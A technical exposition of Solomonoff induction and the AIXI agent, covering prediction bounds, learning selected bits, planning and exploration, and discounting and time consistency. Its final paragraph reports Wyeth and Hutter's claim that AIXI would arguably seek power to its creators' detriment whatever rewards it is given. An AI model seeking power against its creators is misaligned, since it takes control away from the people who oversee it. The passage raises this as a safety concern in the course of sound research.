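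The inequality also limits the number of wrong guesses on a fixed sequence. If the learner always guesses the bit that the mixture considers more probable, each wrong guess adds at least one bit of log loss, because the mixture gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2. The true hypothesis has no loss, so if its weight is 2^(−20), the learner makes at most 20 wrong guesses. Hutter shows that this is the best possible guarantee in general. If 2^20 sequences each begin with a different string of 20 bits, then for any deterministic method, one of them contains the opposite of the method's guess in each of the first 20 rounds.

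### Solomonoff's bound on squared error

If the data are random, even someone who knows the true law μ keeps incurring log loss. A better test is how far the mixture's forecasts are from the true probabilities. Suppose μ is in the class with weight w. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is a 1, given the data so far, and let q be the mixture's forecast. Measured with natural logarithms, the mixture's expected excess log loss in this round is

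d = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the relative entropy of the two forecasts, which is never negative and is zero only when p = q. The inequality for log loss holds on every string, so it also holds on average, and the expected sum of d over all rounds is at most ln(1/w).

An elementary inequality then gives 2(p − q)² ≤ d in every round. The left side is the squared error summed over both symbols, because an error about the 1 always comes with an equal and opposite error about the 0. Therefore

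expected total squared error ≤ ln(1/w)

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses the same measure of error and shows that a predictor that only approximates the mixture can do much worse when the true law has a small weight.

For a weight of 2^(−20), the bound is 20 · ln 2, which is less than 13.9. A round in which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 2 · 0.1² = 0.02 to the total. The expected number of such rounds is therefore at most about 693, however long the sequence.

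If we knew only that the average number of bad rounds is below 693, there could still be a one percent chance of more than 69,000. Hutter cites a sharper result for the Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The total of these distances exceeds ln(1/w) + c with a probability of at most e^(−c/2). The squared error is at most twice the Hellinger distance, so setting c = 10 gives a more than 99 percent chance of fewer than 2,400 bad rounds.

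None of these bounds specifies when the bad predictions will occur. A short program can generate a million ones followed by endless zeros, but nearly any predictor that has learned from the first million bits will assign a low probability to the first zero.

Because the expected total is finite, the errors approach zero with probability one. Sterkenburg obtains this convergence from the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which assumes only that every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ. For ordinary measures, that theorem covers forecasts about the entire future as well as the next symbol, but it does not give a rate of convergence. Interpreted as a theorem about opinions, it means that anyone who is sure that the data follow ν must also be sure that the mixture's forecasts will converge to their own.

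Convergence with probability one allows exceptions. A fair coin could in principle produce ones forever, and the probability the mixture assigns to "all ones" would then approach one, but the sequences on which convergence fails have a total probability of zero.

A more practical limitation is that the mixture's forecasts of rare events can have large relative errors. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* gives an example with two hypotheses. The chance of a 1 in round t is 1/(2t³) under the first and 1/(2t²) under the second. If the first is true and only zeros occur, the mixture's forecast for a 1 approaches the true probability in absolute terms, but the ratio of the forecast to the true probability grows in proportion to t. Such an error could matter a great deal if a rare outcome could cause an unlimited loss.

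### Decisions that do not affect the outcome

Hutter extends the theory from forecasts to decisions with the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The losses are:

| | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0 | 1 |

The agent's choice does not affect the weather, so the agent does not need to plan ahead. It takes the action with the lowest expected loss in the current round, which is the umbrella whenever the probability of rain exceeds 1/8. A forecasting error increases the expected loss only if the forecast and the true probability are on opposite sides of 1/8. For instance, if the true probability is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.1, the agent chooses sunglasses, with an expected loss of 0.2 instead of the umbrella's 0.14.

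Let L be the total expected loss over n rounds for someone who knows μ and always chooses the best action, and let L_ξ be the total for an agent that uses the mixture. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then

L_ξ − L ≤ 2D + 2√(L · D)

where D, the expected total relative entropy over the n rounds, is at most ln(1/w).

The argument starts with a single round. Under the mixture's forecast, the chosen action was at least as good as the truly best one, so it can be worse in reality only because the two forecasts differ. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, this disadvantage is at most the sum of the absolute errors over all outcomes. In the example, the sum is 0.2 and the actual disadvantage is 0.06. The sum is at most √(2d), and adding up over n rounds gives a limit of √(2nD), which Neri Merhav and Meir Feder published in 1998. But this limit keeps growing with the number of rounds even if the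 informed agent never loses anything.

The newer bound avoids this because a wrong choice requires a much larger forecasting error when the right choice is safe. Suppose the task is to guess the next bit, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.51 and the forecast is 0.49, the agent guesses 0. Its expected loss is 0.02 higher than necessary, and the relative entropy is only 0.0008. If the next bit is certain to be a 1, however, the agent guesses 0 only when its forecast for a 1 is at most 1/2. The excess loss is then 1, and the relative entropy is at least ln 2, or 0.69. Since the total relative entropy cannot exceed ln(1/w) on average, the agent can make few such mistakes when the next bit is certain.

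Hutter proves that in any round where the informed agent's expected loss is ℓ, the excess loss is at most 2d + 2√(ℓd). The proof reduces the problem to two possible outcomes and checks the extreme cases. Summing over the rounds then gives the bound on the total excess loss.

With a weight of 2^(−20), the excess loss is at most 28 if the informed agent loses nothing, 264 if it loses 1,000, and 2,383 if it loses 100,000. As a share of the informed agent's loss, this bound falls from 26 percent in the second case to 2.4 percent in the third, and it approaches zero as that loss grows.

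The same theorem limits how long a gambler may have to wait for a profit. In a game from the 2003 paper, a dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white ones, the other with the colours reversed. A fixed rule, perhaps based on the digits of π, determines which die the dealer throws. Each bet on a colour costs $3 and returns $5 if it is right. Someone who knows the rule wins two thirds of the bets and earns an average of 33 cents per round. An agent that uses the universal mixture has a positive expected profit after at most about 229 · K(μ) rounds, or about 23,000 rounds if the whole law has a complexity of 100 bits. The limit is this high because the average profit is small compared with the $5 difference between winning and losing a bet.

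No other method can improve on the general bound by much more than a factor of two. Each string of n bits defines a law under which every bit of that string is slightly more likely than its opposite, independently of the rest. Earlier bits then carry no information about later ones. Averaged over all these laws, any method guesses wrong half the time, so under at least one law it does no better than chance, while someone who knew that law would have a small advantage in every round.

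### Complex laws

When each law has weight 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits, the bound on total squared error is 0.69 times the complexity of the true law. For a law of a million bits, the bound is about 693,000. A single round contributes at most 2, so the bound allows the maximum error in every one of the first 346,000 rounds.

Hutter notes that for most laws, by a counting argument, the number of errors must be proportional to the law's complexity, so slow learning is unavoidable. If a law contains a million arbitrary bits that all affect the data, no predictor can know them in advance.

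For some complex laws, though, the bound is very loose. Suppose a coin's bias is a number with a million random binary digits. The complexity of this law is about a million bits, but Laplace's rule, which has a short program, predicts the coin very well. Over a million tosses, its expected total log loss is about ten bits higher than that of a predictor who knows the bias exactly. This is because a million tosses determine the bias only to within about 1/1000, and it takes about ten bits to specify a number that precisely. The mixture's total loss is at most a constant more than that of Laplace's rule, so it also learns the coin's bias quickly.

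More generally, a good approximation to the true law is enough, even if the true law is not in the class. Hutter shows that if some hypothesis with weight w stays within a total relative entropy of c from the truth, then D is at most ln(1/w) + c.

### Predictable bits in an unpredictable sequence

Sometimes no hypothesis in the class approximates the whole source of the data, but part of the data is still easy to predict. Consider a sequence in which the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, such as 00 11 11 00 11. A child would soon learn to predict the even-numbered bits. But if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable law, the whole sequence does not follow one either, so Solomonoff's bound does not apply.

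Classification problems often have this structure. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, use the example of character images, each followed by its correct label. A simple rule may connect the labels to the images even if no simple law generates the images. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, make the same point with films. Black-and-white films are easy to tell from colour ones, but a law that generates realistic films would be very complex. The usual bound grows with the complexity of the films and the labels together.

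In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2010) still listed as an open question whether the universal mixture can learn such patterns. A year later, Lattimore and colleagues found that the answer depends on whether the forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to one, a detail that rarely matters elsewhere.

The coin-flip distribution M loses some probability at each symbol, which one can interpret as the chance that the data end there. Lattimore and colleagues use strings after which this chance is close to one. A procedure for building such a string fixes a number n, starts with the empty string, and approximates M from below. Whenever the approximation shows that adding some bit would give a string with probability above 2^(−n), the procedure adds the opposite bit. Each step gives up more than 2^(−n) of probability, so the procedure must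 stop adding bits at some string z. Each of the two one-bit continuations of z has probability at most 2^(−n).

But z is much more probable than that, because a program can construct it from n alone, and specifying n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits. For n = 100, the probability of z is at least about 2^(−13), up to a constant factor, while its two continuations have a total probability of at most 2^(−99). After z, M therefore assigns nearly all its probability to the data ending there.

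Joining suitable strings of this kind produces an infinite sequence in which this happens infinitely often. The counterexample is this sequence with every bit written twice. At infinitely many even positions, M assigns at least a fixed share of its probability to the data ending there, so the probability it gives the repeated bit does not converge to one. The wrong bit gets almost none of the missing probability, so M can still be used to guess the repeated bit correctly from some point on.

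The solution is to divide the forecasts for 0 and 1 by their sum. Solomonoff used and defended this normalisation. It makes the forecasts no harder to compute, since both versions are limit-computable. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised version learns every computable pattern of this type. Suppose a computable rule predicts the next bit at infinitely many positions, makes no prediction at the others, and is never wrong. Then the normalised forecasts for the bits it predicts converge to one, whatever the other bits are.

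The proof cuts off each program that violates the rule at its first violation, which turns it into a program that prints a finite string and halts. As the beginning of a sequence gets longer, the total probability of the programs that print it and halt becomes negligible compared with the probability that M gives it. The wrong bits therefore get a vanishing share of M's probability. The comparison of these probabilities relied on an unpublished result by Steffen Lempp and three colleagues, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of it. The proof also gave no rate of convergence.

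In October 2026, Bauwens and Kuznetsov derived rates by a different method. They use a game in which Alice gradually assigns probability to violations of the pattern, and Bob responds by assigning probability to strings that follow it, so that the violations stay relatively small along every branch. Bob has a computable winning strategy, so his probabilities form a lower semicomputable semimeasure, which M dominates. For a pattern with a program of k bits, the total squared error is therefore at most a constant times k⁴ · 4^k. Because this total is finite, the errors approach zero, and the proof no longer depends on the unpublished result.

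The guarantee is still much weaker than the one for complete laws. For k = 20, the factor 4^k alone is about a trillion, while the corresponding bound for a complete law is 13.9. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the exponential growth is necessary. They show that the total of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, at least as fast as log N/(log log N)² for some patterns and infinitely many lengths N. This rules out Lattimore and colleagues' suggestion that the total might be at most proportional to the rule's complexity.

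Classification is easier than the general case. If the classifier runs within a fixed computable time limit, the total squared error is at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴. The unsquared errors can still add up without limit, even for a classifier that always answers 0. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that this growth disappears if the predictor takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Research on universal reinforcement learning likewise takes the agent's actions as given.

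## Choosing actions with the universal mixture

When the agent acts, each hypothesis is a program that takes actions as input and prints percepts as output. The program has to print the percept of each round before it reads the next action, so no percept can depend on an action that the agent has not yet taken. The universal mixture over environments is

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the sum runs over all programs q that print the percepts e₁…eₜ when they read the actions a₁…aₜ. This is Solomonoff's formula with a second input, and Hutter used it in 2000 to define AIXI. As with strings, an explicit mixture of all lower semicomputable environments, each with weight 2^(−K), is an equivalent definition. Since percepts include rewards, every program also contains a rule for handing out rewards. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accordingly describes the prior as covering both environments and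 reward functions, with simpler ones exponentially more likely.

Dominance now holds separately for every sequence of actions: whatever the agent does, ξ gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any environment in the class gives them. Bayes' rule also keeps its form:

new weight of ν = old weight of ν · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

The action a appears only to the right of the bar, so choosing an action does not change any of the weights, and only the percept that follows can.

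### Actions as inputs, not as evidence

One could instead treat the whole history as a single string of alternating actions and percepts, and apply Solomonoff's original mixture to it. Each hypothesis would then predict the actions as well as the percepts, and would gain weight whenever it predicted the actions well.

In the example of the device with two buttons, an agent that counts its own action as evidence can choose the wrong button. With a discount factor of 0.9, button A has a value of 0.5, and button B has a value of 0.9 times the probability that its lamp turns green. Suppose there are two hypotheses with equal weights. Under the first, the agent presses B with probability 0.9, and B turns its lamp green. Under the second, the agent presses B with probability 0.1, and B turns its lamp red. If the agent counts its action as evidence, pressing B makes the first hypothesis nine times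 as likely as the second. Green then has a probability of 0.9, and B has a value of 0.81, more than A's 0.5. If the agent treats its action only as an input, the weights stay equal, B has a value of 0.45, and A is the better choice.

The second calculation is the right one here, because pressing a button does not rewire the device. Seeing a technician press B would give the agent evidence about the wiring, since the technician might know it. But the agent computes its own action from the history, so the action provides no further information about the wiring.

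*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such mistakes delusions. It studies sequence models, such as language models, that choose actions by predicting which action comes next. The delusions arise when a hidden factor, like the technician's knowledge of the wiring, influences both the actions and the observations in the data. The remedy is to treat each action the agent generates as an outside intervention, so that the agent learns about the task only from the action's effects. Without such a hidden factor, conditioning on the actions does no harm.

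The single-string mixture can also fail to learn a trivial environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider one that returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as the reward. They apply the result of Lattimore and colleagues about sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it. For some sequences of actions, the single-string mixture keeps giving the copied bit a probability well below one, and the probability it assigns to the full series of correct percepts falls to zero. The mixture over environments cannot fail in this way because it contains the copying environment with some weight w, so it gives the correct percepts a probability of at least w for any actions.

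This second argument is weaker than it looks. Normalising the single-string mixture fixes the failure in every deterministic environment, though whether it does so in stochastic environments is an open question. The counterexample also needs an adversary to pick the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether an agent planning with the single-string mixture would ever pick them itself. The causal argument is the main reason for treating actions as inputs.

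That reason depends on the agent being separate from its environment. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) points out that in AIXI's framework the environment can respond to the agent's action but not to the policy behind it or to the agent's confidence in its choice. If the environment contains a copy of the agent, the agent's choice is evidence of what the copy will do. Meulemans and colleagues therefore make the opposite choice and have their agents treat their own actions as evidence about the world.

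### The AIXI formula

AIXI is the agent that results from putting ξ in place of the true environment in the Bellman equation. In its simplest version, the agent lives for m rounds and adds up its rewards without discounting. In round k it takes the action

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The parentheses after each sum or maximum contain the variable it runs over, and argmax picks the action that attains the maximum. The last sum runs over the programs q that print e₁…eₘ when they read a₁…aₘ.

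The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. A complete scenario consists of the actual history up to round k − 1 and one possible continuation up to round m. The innermost sum adds the weights of all programs that would turn the scenario's actions into its percepts. Since the first k − 1 rounds have already happened, a program that would have printed different percepts in those rounds contributes nothing. AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way, and the formula has no separate step for fitting a model.

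Every program here is deterministic, but the mixture still includes noisy environments because Hutter treats them as mixtures of deterministic ones. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin correspond to 1,024 programs, one for each possible series of results. Each program is about ten bits longer than the shared part that describes the rest of the environment. Every toss eliminates half of the remaining programs, so the coin hypothesis loses half its total weight, just as it does under Bayes' rule.

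The next factor is the scenario's total reward from round k onwards, which its percepts include. We then evaluate the formula backwards from the last round to the choice of aₖ, alternately summing over percepts and maximizing over actions, as in the Bellman equation. Dividing by the total weight of the surviving programs would turn the sums into averages, but that total is the same for every action, so leaving out the division doesn't change which action is best.

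Hutter also gives a second version of the formula, which chooses a whole policy at once. For each policy, it multiplies the total reward in every surviving program by that program's weight and adds up the results, then selects the policy with the highest sum. The two versions choose the same actions, which is possible because a policy already specifies what to do after every percept that might arrive. Leike notes that planning again after each percept, with updated weights, therefore produces the same plan, provided that the discounting is consistent over time.

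To apply the formula, one must still choose the reference machine, the sets of possible actions and percepts, and the lifetime m. One can also replace the sum of rewards with another measure of how good a history is, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does.

### The price of trying an unknown lever

Suppose a safe lever gives a reward of 0.6 in every round. A second lever, which the agent has never pulled, either always gives 1 or always gives 0. The two hypotheses about the second lever have programs of equal length, so each has a weight of 1/2.

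With one round left, the unknown lever has an expected reward of 0.5 and the safe one is better. With two rounds left, the agent can use what it learns in the first. If the unknown lever pays 1, the agent pulls it again, for a total of 2. If it pays 0, the agent goes back to the safe lever, for a total of 0.6. The average is

0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 1.3

compared with 1.2 for pulling the safe lever twice. So with two rounds left, the agent should try the unknown lever.

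The advantage comes entirely from letting the second action depend on the first percept. If the agent had to commit to both actions in advance, the unknown lever followed by the safe one would yield only 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and pulling the safe lever twice would be best.

Now suppose that the program for "always 1" is two bits longer than the program for "always 0". Its weight is then a quarter of the other's, and after scaling the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. With m rounds left, trying the unknown lever first has an expected total of

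0.2 · m + 0.8 · 0.6 · (m − 1)

because a good lever pays 1 in all m rounds, while a bad one costs the agent a round and leaves m − 1 rounds at 0.6.

| Rounds left | Safe lever throughout | Unknown lever first, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Unknown lever first, weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 4.28 |

With the longer program, the two plans tie at six rounds, and trying the lever pays only from seven rounds.

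The general rule is simple. If the lever is bad, trying it costs 0.6 once. If it is good, switching to it brings an extra 0.4 in every round. When the program for the good hypothesis is d bits longer, the odds against it are 2^d to 1, so the trial pays if

m > 1.5 · 2^d

Each additional bit doubles the number of rounds the agent needs to justify the trial. At ten bits it needs more than 1,536 rounds, and at twenty bits more than 1.5 million. If the trial is worth making at all, the agent should make it in the first round, since waiting only leaves fewer rounds in which a good lever can offset the risk.

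In the formula, information has value only to the extent that it improves the agent's decisions, and planning over several rounds calculates this value. The lengths of the programs determine how likely the information is to be favorable, and therefore how many future rounds the agent needs before it will give up immediate reward to obtain it.

This makes the choice of reference machine matter more than it did for prediction. For someone who only watches a lever that always gives a reward of 1, reducing the scaled weight of the true hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the limit on total excess log loss from 1 bit to 2.3 bits, a small, one-time increase. But for an agent with five rounds left, the same reduction in weight determines whether it ever pulls the lever.

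With equal weights and two rounds left, not knowing which lever is better lowers the agent's expected earnings by 0.3. An informed agent would earn 2 if the unknown lever is good and 1.2 if it is bad, or 1.6 on average, while an agent that has to find out expects 1.3. Leike proves that, in general, the best value under a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the best values in the separate environments.

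### Learning the value of what the agent does

The convergence results for prediction carry over to an agent that acts, as long as we consider only predictions of what follows the actions it actually takes. A policy π combined with the true environment μ gives a probability for every history, and so does the same policy combined with ξ. Both probabilities contain the same factors for the actions, so these cancel when we divide one by the other, and dominance bounds the ratio as it did for strings. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in this proof. The expected total squared error of the forecasts is at most 0.69 times the complexity of μ, plus a constant.

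Leike turns this into a theorem about values. For every environment μ in the class and every policy π,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

with probability one, as the history h grows while the agent follows π in μ. The proof uses the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, by which the mixture's forecasts about the entire future converge to the true probabilities. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the two values can differ by no more than the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and μ give to any event. This is on-policy convergence: the agent learns to predict how well its own policy will do.

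But it need not learn how well any other policy would do. Take the two levers again with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and let the agent live forever with a discount factor of 0.8. Trying the unknown lever has a value of

0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.584

which is less than 0.6, so the agent pulls the safe lever. That tells it nothing about the other one, the weights stay the same, and the agent faces an identical choice in the next round. It pulls the safe lever forever. Its estimate of its own value, 0.6, is exactly right from the start. If the unknown lever is in fact good, the agent could have had a value of 1, and the theorem still holds.

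A passive predictor can't get stuck like this. Someone who takes an umbrella still sees whether it rains, and can work out how the sunglasses would have done. Each observation shows how every possible decision would have turned out, so accurate forecasts are enough for good decisions. But the agent with the levers sees only the result of the action it chose. To find the best action, it also needs correct forecasts for the actions it rejects, and convergence along the actual history does not provide them. Hutter acknowledged this gap in the report of December 2000.

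The gap can be very large even when nothing is irreversible. In one of Hutter's examples, only one of many possible actions is correct. Suppose there are 2^20 levers, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the rest always give 0. Specifying the right lever takes about 20 bits. In passive prediction, if the true law is deterministic and has a weight of 2^(−20), the predictor makes at most 20 wrong guesses, because each one removes at least half of the remaining weight. With the levers, a failed pull rules out only one lever, so whatever order an agent tries them in, there is an environment where it fails 1,048,575 times.

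The agent's forecasts are very accurate throughout. After half the levers have failed, the mixture gives the next one a probability of about 1 in 524,288 of paying, and the correct probability is almost always zero. So an agent can make only small forecasting errors and still earn nothing for half a million rounds.

No other agent without prior knowledge of the right lever can do better, so Hutter does not count this against AIXI. But the example does rule out a useful guarantee that, like Solomonoff's, depends only on the complexity of the environment. Hutter looked for further conditions that would help, such as requiring that forecast errors for untried actions stay within a constant multiple of the error for the action taken. If the horizon is also bounded, the agent's decisions then approach those of an agent that knows μ, in the sense that deviations that substantially reduce expected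 reward become rare. Hutter concedes that some relevant environments do not meet this condition, and the environment with many levers clearly doesn't.

An agent can learn about its environment faster from observations than from trial and error. If a notice on the wall gives 17 of the 20 bits that identify the lever, and the agent has learned to read it, only eight levers remain. Hutter uses this to argue that even a bound that grows like 2^K can be useful later in the agent's life, once K counts only the part of the environment that the percepts have not yet revealed.

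An agent can also use induction to choose actions without simulating the environment or planning ahead. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) applies induction directly to returns, meaning the rewards it collects over a fixed number of rounds. It predicts the return for each available action from the history and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small fixed probability, it picks an action at random instead, which gives it data about actions it would otherwise have rejected.

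### Prediction, games and optimisation as special cases

To support the claim that AIXI is universal, Hutter translates several standard problems into actions, percepts and rewards. For each problem, he first checks that an agent that knows μ behaves like the best known method, and then examines what changes when ξ replaces μ. In the first step, the agent's behavior generally matches that method exactly. The second step is harder, because AIXI also has to find out which kind of problem it faces.

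#### Sequence prediction

The action is a guess at the next bit, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The agent needs no separate observation, because its guess and the reward together reveal the bit. An agent that knows μ guesses the more probable bit each time, as an ordinary predictor would. Planning ahead does not help, because the guess affects neither the sequence nor what the agent learns about it.

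The known guarantee for acting with ξ is much weaker than Solomonoff's guarantee for prediction. Hutter proves that an agent that looks one round ahead makes at most a constant times 2^K wrong guesses on a computable sequence of complexity K. For K = 20, this bound is about a million times the constant, whereas a dedicated predictor makes around 20 errors.

The difference comes from the size of the class. If a dedicated predictor guesses 0 and is wrong, the bit must have been 1. But AIXI's class also contains environments where both guesses would have failed in that round, so a failure with 0 does not show that 1 would have succeeded. The proof can rely only on each error eliminating at least one of the about 2^K programs of up to about K bits. Hutter suspected that the true number of errors is proportional to K, and could not construct a sequence on which AIXI does worse. In his 2012 survey,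 he still described the rigorous results on AIXI as a predictor as "weak and limited".

#### Games

In a two-player game, the agent's moves are actions, the opponent's replies are observations, and the only reward comes at the end. If the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the agent, only one reply to each move has positive probability, and the average over percepts reduces to the value of that reply. The formula then alternates between the agent's best move and the opponent's most damaging one, which is the minimax rule of game theory.

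An agent that does not know the rules of chess cannot learn to play from one game, because the first informative reward arrives when the game is over. Hutter sketches how AIXI might learn chess over many games. If an illegal move loses immediately, the agent soon learns which moves are legal. It then learns to recognise positions that lead to defeat and to delay defeat as long as possible. Eventually it wins a game by luck, or guesses that checkmating the opponent is good because being checkmated is bad. From then on it knows the whole game and can plan. Hutter's argument is informal and does not bound the number of games needed.

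AIXI should do better than minimax against a weak opponent. If the opponent regularly overlooks a certain threat, a move that relies on this oversight can have a higher expected reward than the move that is safest against perfect play. AIXI averages over the opponent's likely moves, so it will choose the riskier move once the history supports it.

#### Finding the minimum of a function

In function minimization, the action is an input to an unknown function, the observation is the function's value, and the reward is the negative of that value. Examples include designing a car that costs as little as possible and finding paintings that a certain person likes.

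Hutter uses a small example to show why looking one round ahead fails here. A function has two possible inputs, each of its values is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all 16 such functions are equally likely. The agent tries the first input and gets 2. The second input has an average value of 2.5, so an agent that minimises only the next value will stay with the first input forever, even though the second has a one in four chance of giving 1.

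Suppose the goal is to minimise the sum of the values over n further rounds. Staying with the first input gives a total of 2n. Trying the second input once, and then using the better of the two, gives an average total of 1.75n + 0.75. The totals are equal at three rounds, and trying the second input is better from four rounds on. If instead only the lowest value found counts, the agent should try the second input even with a single round left, since a bad result would leave the lowest value unchanged.

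For the universal version of this problem, Hutter proves that with finitely many inputs and a long enough horizon, the agent will eventually test every input. It is unknown how good its early guesses are. The translation is also pointless if the function is already known and easy to evaluate. In the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of towns, an agent with unlimited computing power can compare all the routes before it acts, but as Hutter says, this replaces a hard problem with an incomputable agent.

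#### Learning from examples

An agent often learns slowly from rewards alone, but Hutter argues that AIXI would also learn from a teacher's examples, although nobody designed it to. Suppose the agent observes pictures with names attached and gets a reward for supplying a name when one is missing. Even without rewards, the short programs that reproduce the observations will come to contain the rule that links pictures to names. The agent then only has to learn from rewards to apply that rule when a name is missing. If the rule takes 1,000 bits and the instruction to apply it takes 10, the rewards need to supply about 10 bits of information, instead of the 1,010 they would have to supply without the examples.

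## Setting the goal, the horizon and the value of histories that end

Universal induction supplies the probabilities in the AIXI formula, but the designer still decides what the agent adds up and how far ahead it looks. The designer must also decide what a history is worth if it ends early, because some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts. Two agents with identical beliefs can choose opposite actions because their designers made these choices differently.

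### How far ahead the agent looks

Leike measures patience by the effective horizon, the number of steps it takes until only a given fraction of the remaining discount weight is left. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, sets that fraction at one half and compares several discount rules. Three of them give the following horizons:

| Rule | Weight of the reward at step t | Horizon at step 1 | Horizon at step 501 |
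|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps | 1 up to step 1,000, then 0 | 500 | 250 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 0.95^t | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t + 1)) | 1 | 501 |

An agent with a fixed lifetime grows less patient as the end approaches, and the designer has to know the lifetime in advance. Geometric discounting keeps patience constant, but some task needs a longer horizon than any the designer chooses. Hutter notes that five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess. Under quadratic discounting, the horizon equals the agent's age, so the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance. Hutter compares this with people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead.

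Growing patience can change what the agent finds out. Take again the safe lever that pays 0.6 and the unknown lever that pays 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The agent with γ at 0.8 never tries the unknown lever, and for it the current step always carries 20 percent of the remaining weight. Under quadratic discounting, the current step's share at step k is only 1/(k + 1). Compared with never trying, a first trial at step k brings an expected gain of

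0.08/k − 0.48/(k(k + 1))

This is negative before step 5 and highest at steps 10 and 11, where it is equal. The agent therefore pulls the safe lever at least nine times before trying the other one.

A finite effective horizon also limits how far ahead the agent has to plan. Leike proves that ignoring all rewards beyond the ε-effective horizon changes a policy's value by at most ε. With γ at 0.95, planning 90 steps ahead captures all but 0.01 of the value.

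Without discounting, an immortal agent may never act. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k if it first presses a button at step k. With a lifetime of m steps, the best plan is to wait until step m and collect almost 1. As m grows without limit, so does the wait, and in the limit the agent never presses the button and receives no reward.

The long-run average reward can still be a useful measure. Hutter proves that, for any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum, the average and the discounted value have the same limit whenever both limits exist. But one limit may exist without the other. Suppose the rewards are one 1, then two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average approaches 1/2, and so does the value under quadratic discounting. Under geometric discounting, the value keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the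 runs eventually become longer than the horizon.

### Keeping to a plan

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out which discount rules cause such reversals. They let the agent change the weights it gives to future rewards at each step. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, at each step, its weights for the remaining rewards are a constant multiple of its original weights for those rewards.

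A choice between two future rewards depends only on the ratio of their weights. If that ratio changes over time, then in some environment the agent's preference between two rewards will reverse. When the weight depends only on the length of the delay, geometric discounting is the only rule that keeps all the ratios fixed, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955. Fixed lifetimes and quadratic discounting also keep the ratios fixed, because they attach each weight to a date instead of a delay.

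Hyperbolic discounting, with weights of the form 1/(1 + κ · delay), fails the test. So does a moving window, in which the agent always counts the next h steps equally and ignores the rest. Suppose the window covers two steps and the agent can collect one reward, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. At step 1 it prefers to wait for the 2/3, then at step 2 it prefers to wait for the 3/4, and it keeps waiting forever, though it could have taken a reward at any step. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 values the first four options at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, so it plans to collect the reward at step 3 and does.

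Game-playing programs often use a moving window, and Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely does serious harm, since few strategic games have rewards like these. They also show that the loss is at most the sum of the changes in the weights over the relevant period, up to an arbitrarily small error. Rounding errors, or cutting off geometric weights at a great depth, therefore cause little loss.

An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Suppose it now weights rewards at the first three steps by 2, 1 and 2, but at step 2 it will weight the second and third steps by 3 and 1. It can take a reward of 4 now, for a weighted total of 8. Or it can take 1 now and then choose between a reward of 3 at step 2 and rewards of 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. Including the 1 it takes now, these options total 5 and 9 by its present weights, so it would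 prefer to wait for the later reward. But at step 2 the same options will be worth 9 and 6, and it will take the early reward. It is therefore sensible to take the 4 now, since by its present weights 8 is better than the 5 it would end up with.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a policy from which no later self wants to deviate always exists, but there may be several. With the two-step window there are two, one that collects at odd steps and one at even steps. Lattimore and Hutter take this ambiguity as a further reason to use consistent weights.

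### Rewards or a utility function

AIXI receives its goal through its percepts, which include rewards. The goal can instead be a utility function that assigns a number to every possible history, and then the percepts need not include rewards. The usual agent is the special case whose utility is the discounted sum of the rewards in the history. Wyeth and Hutter give a practical reason for this generalisation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They say AIXI would arguably seek power to its creators' detriment whatever rewards they gave it, so a goal that users can specify directly might be safer.

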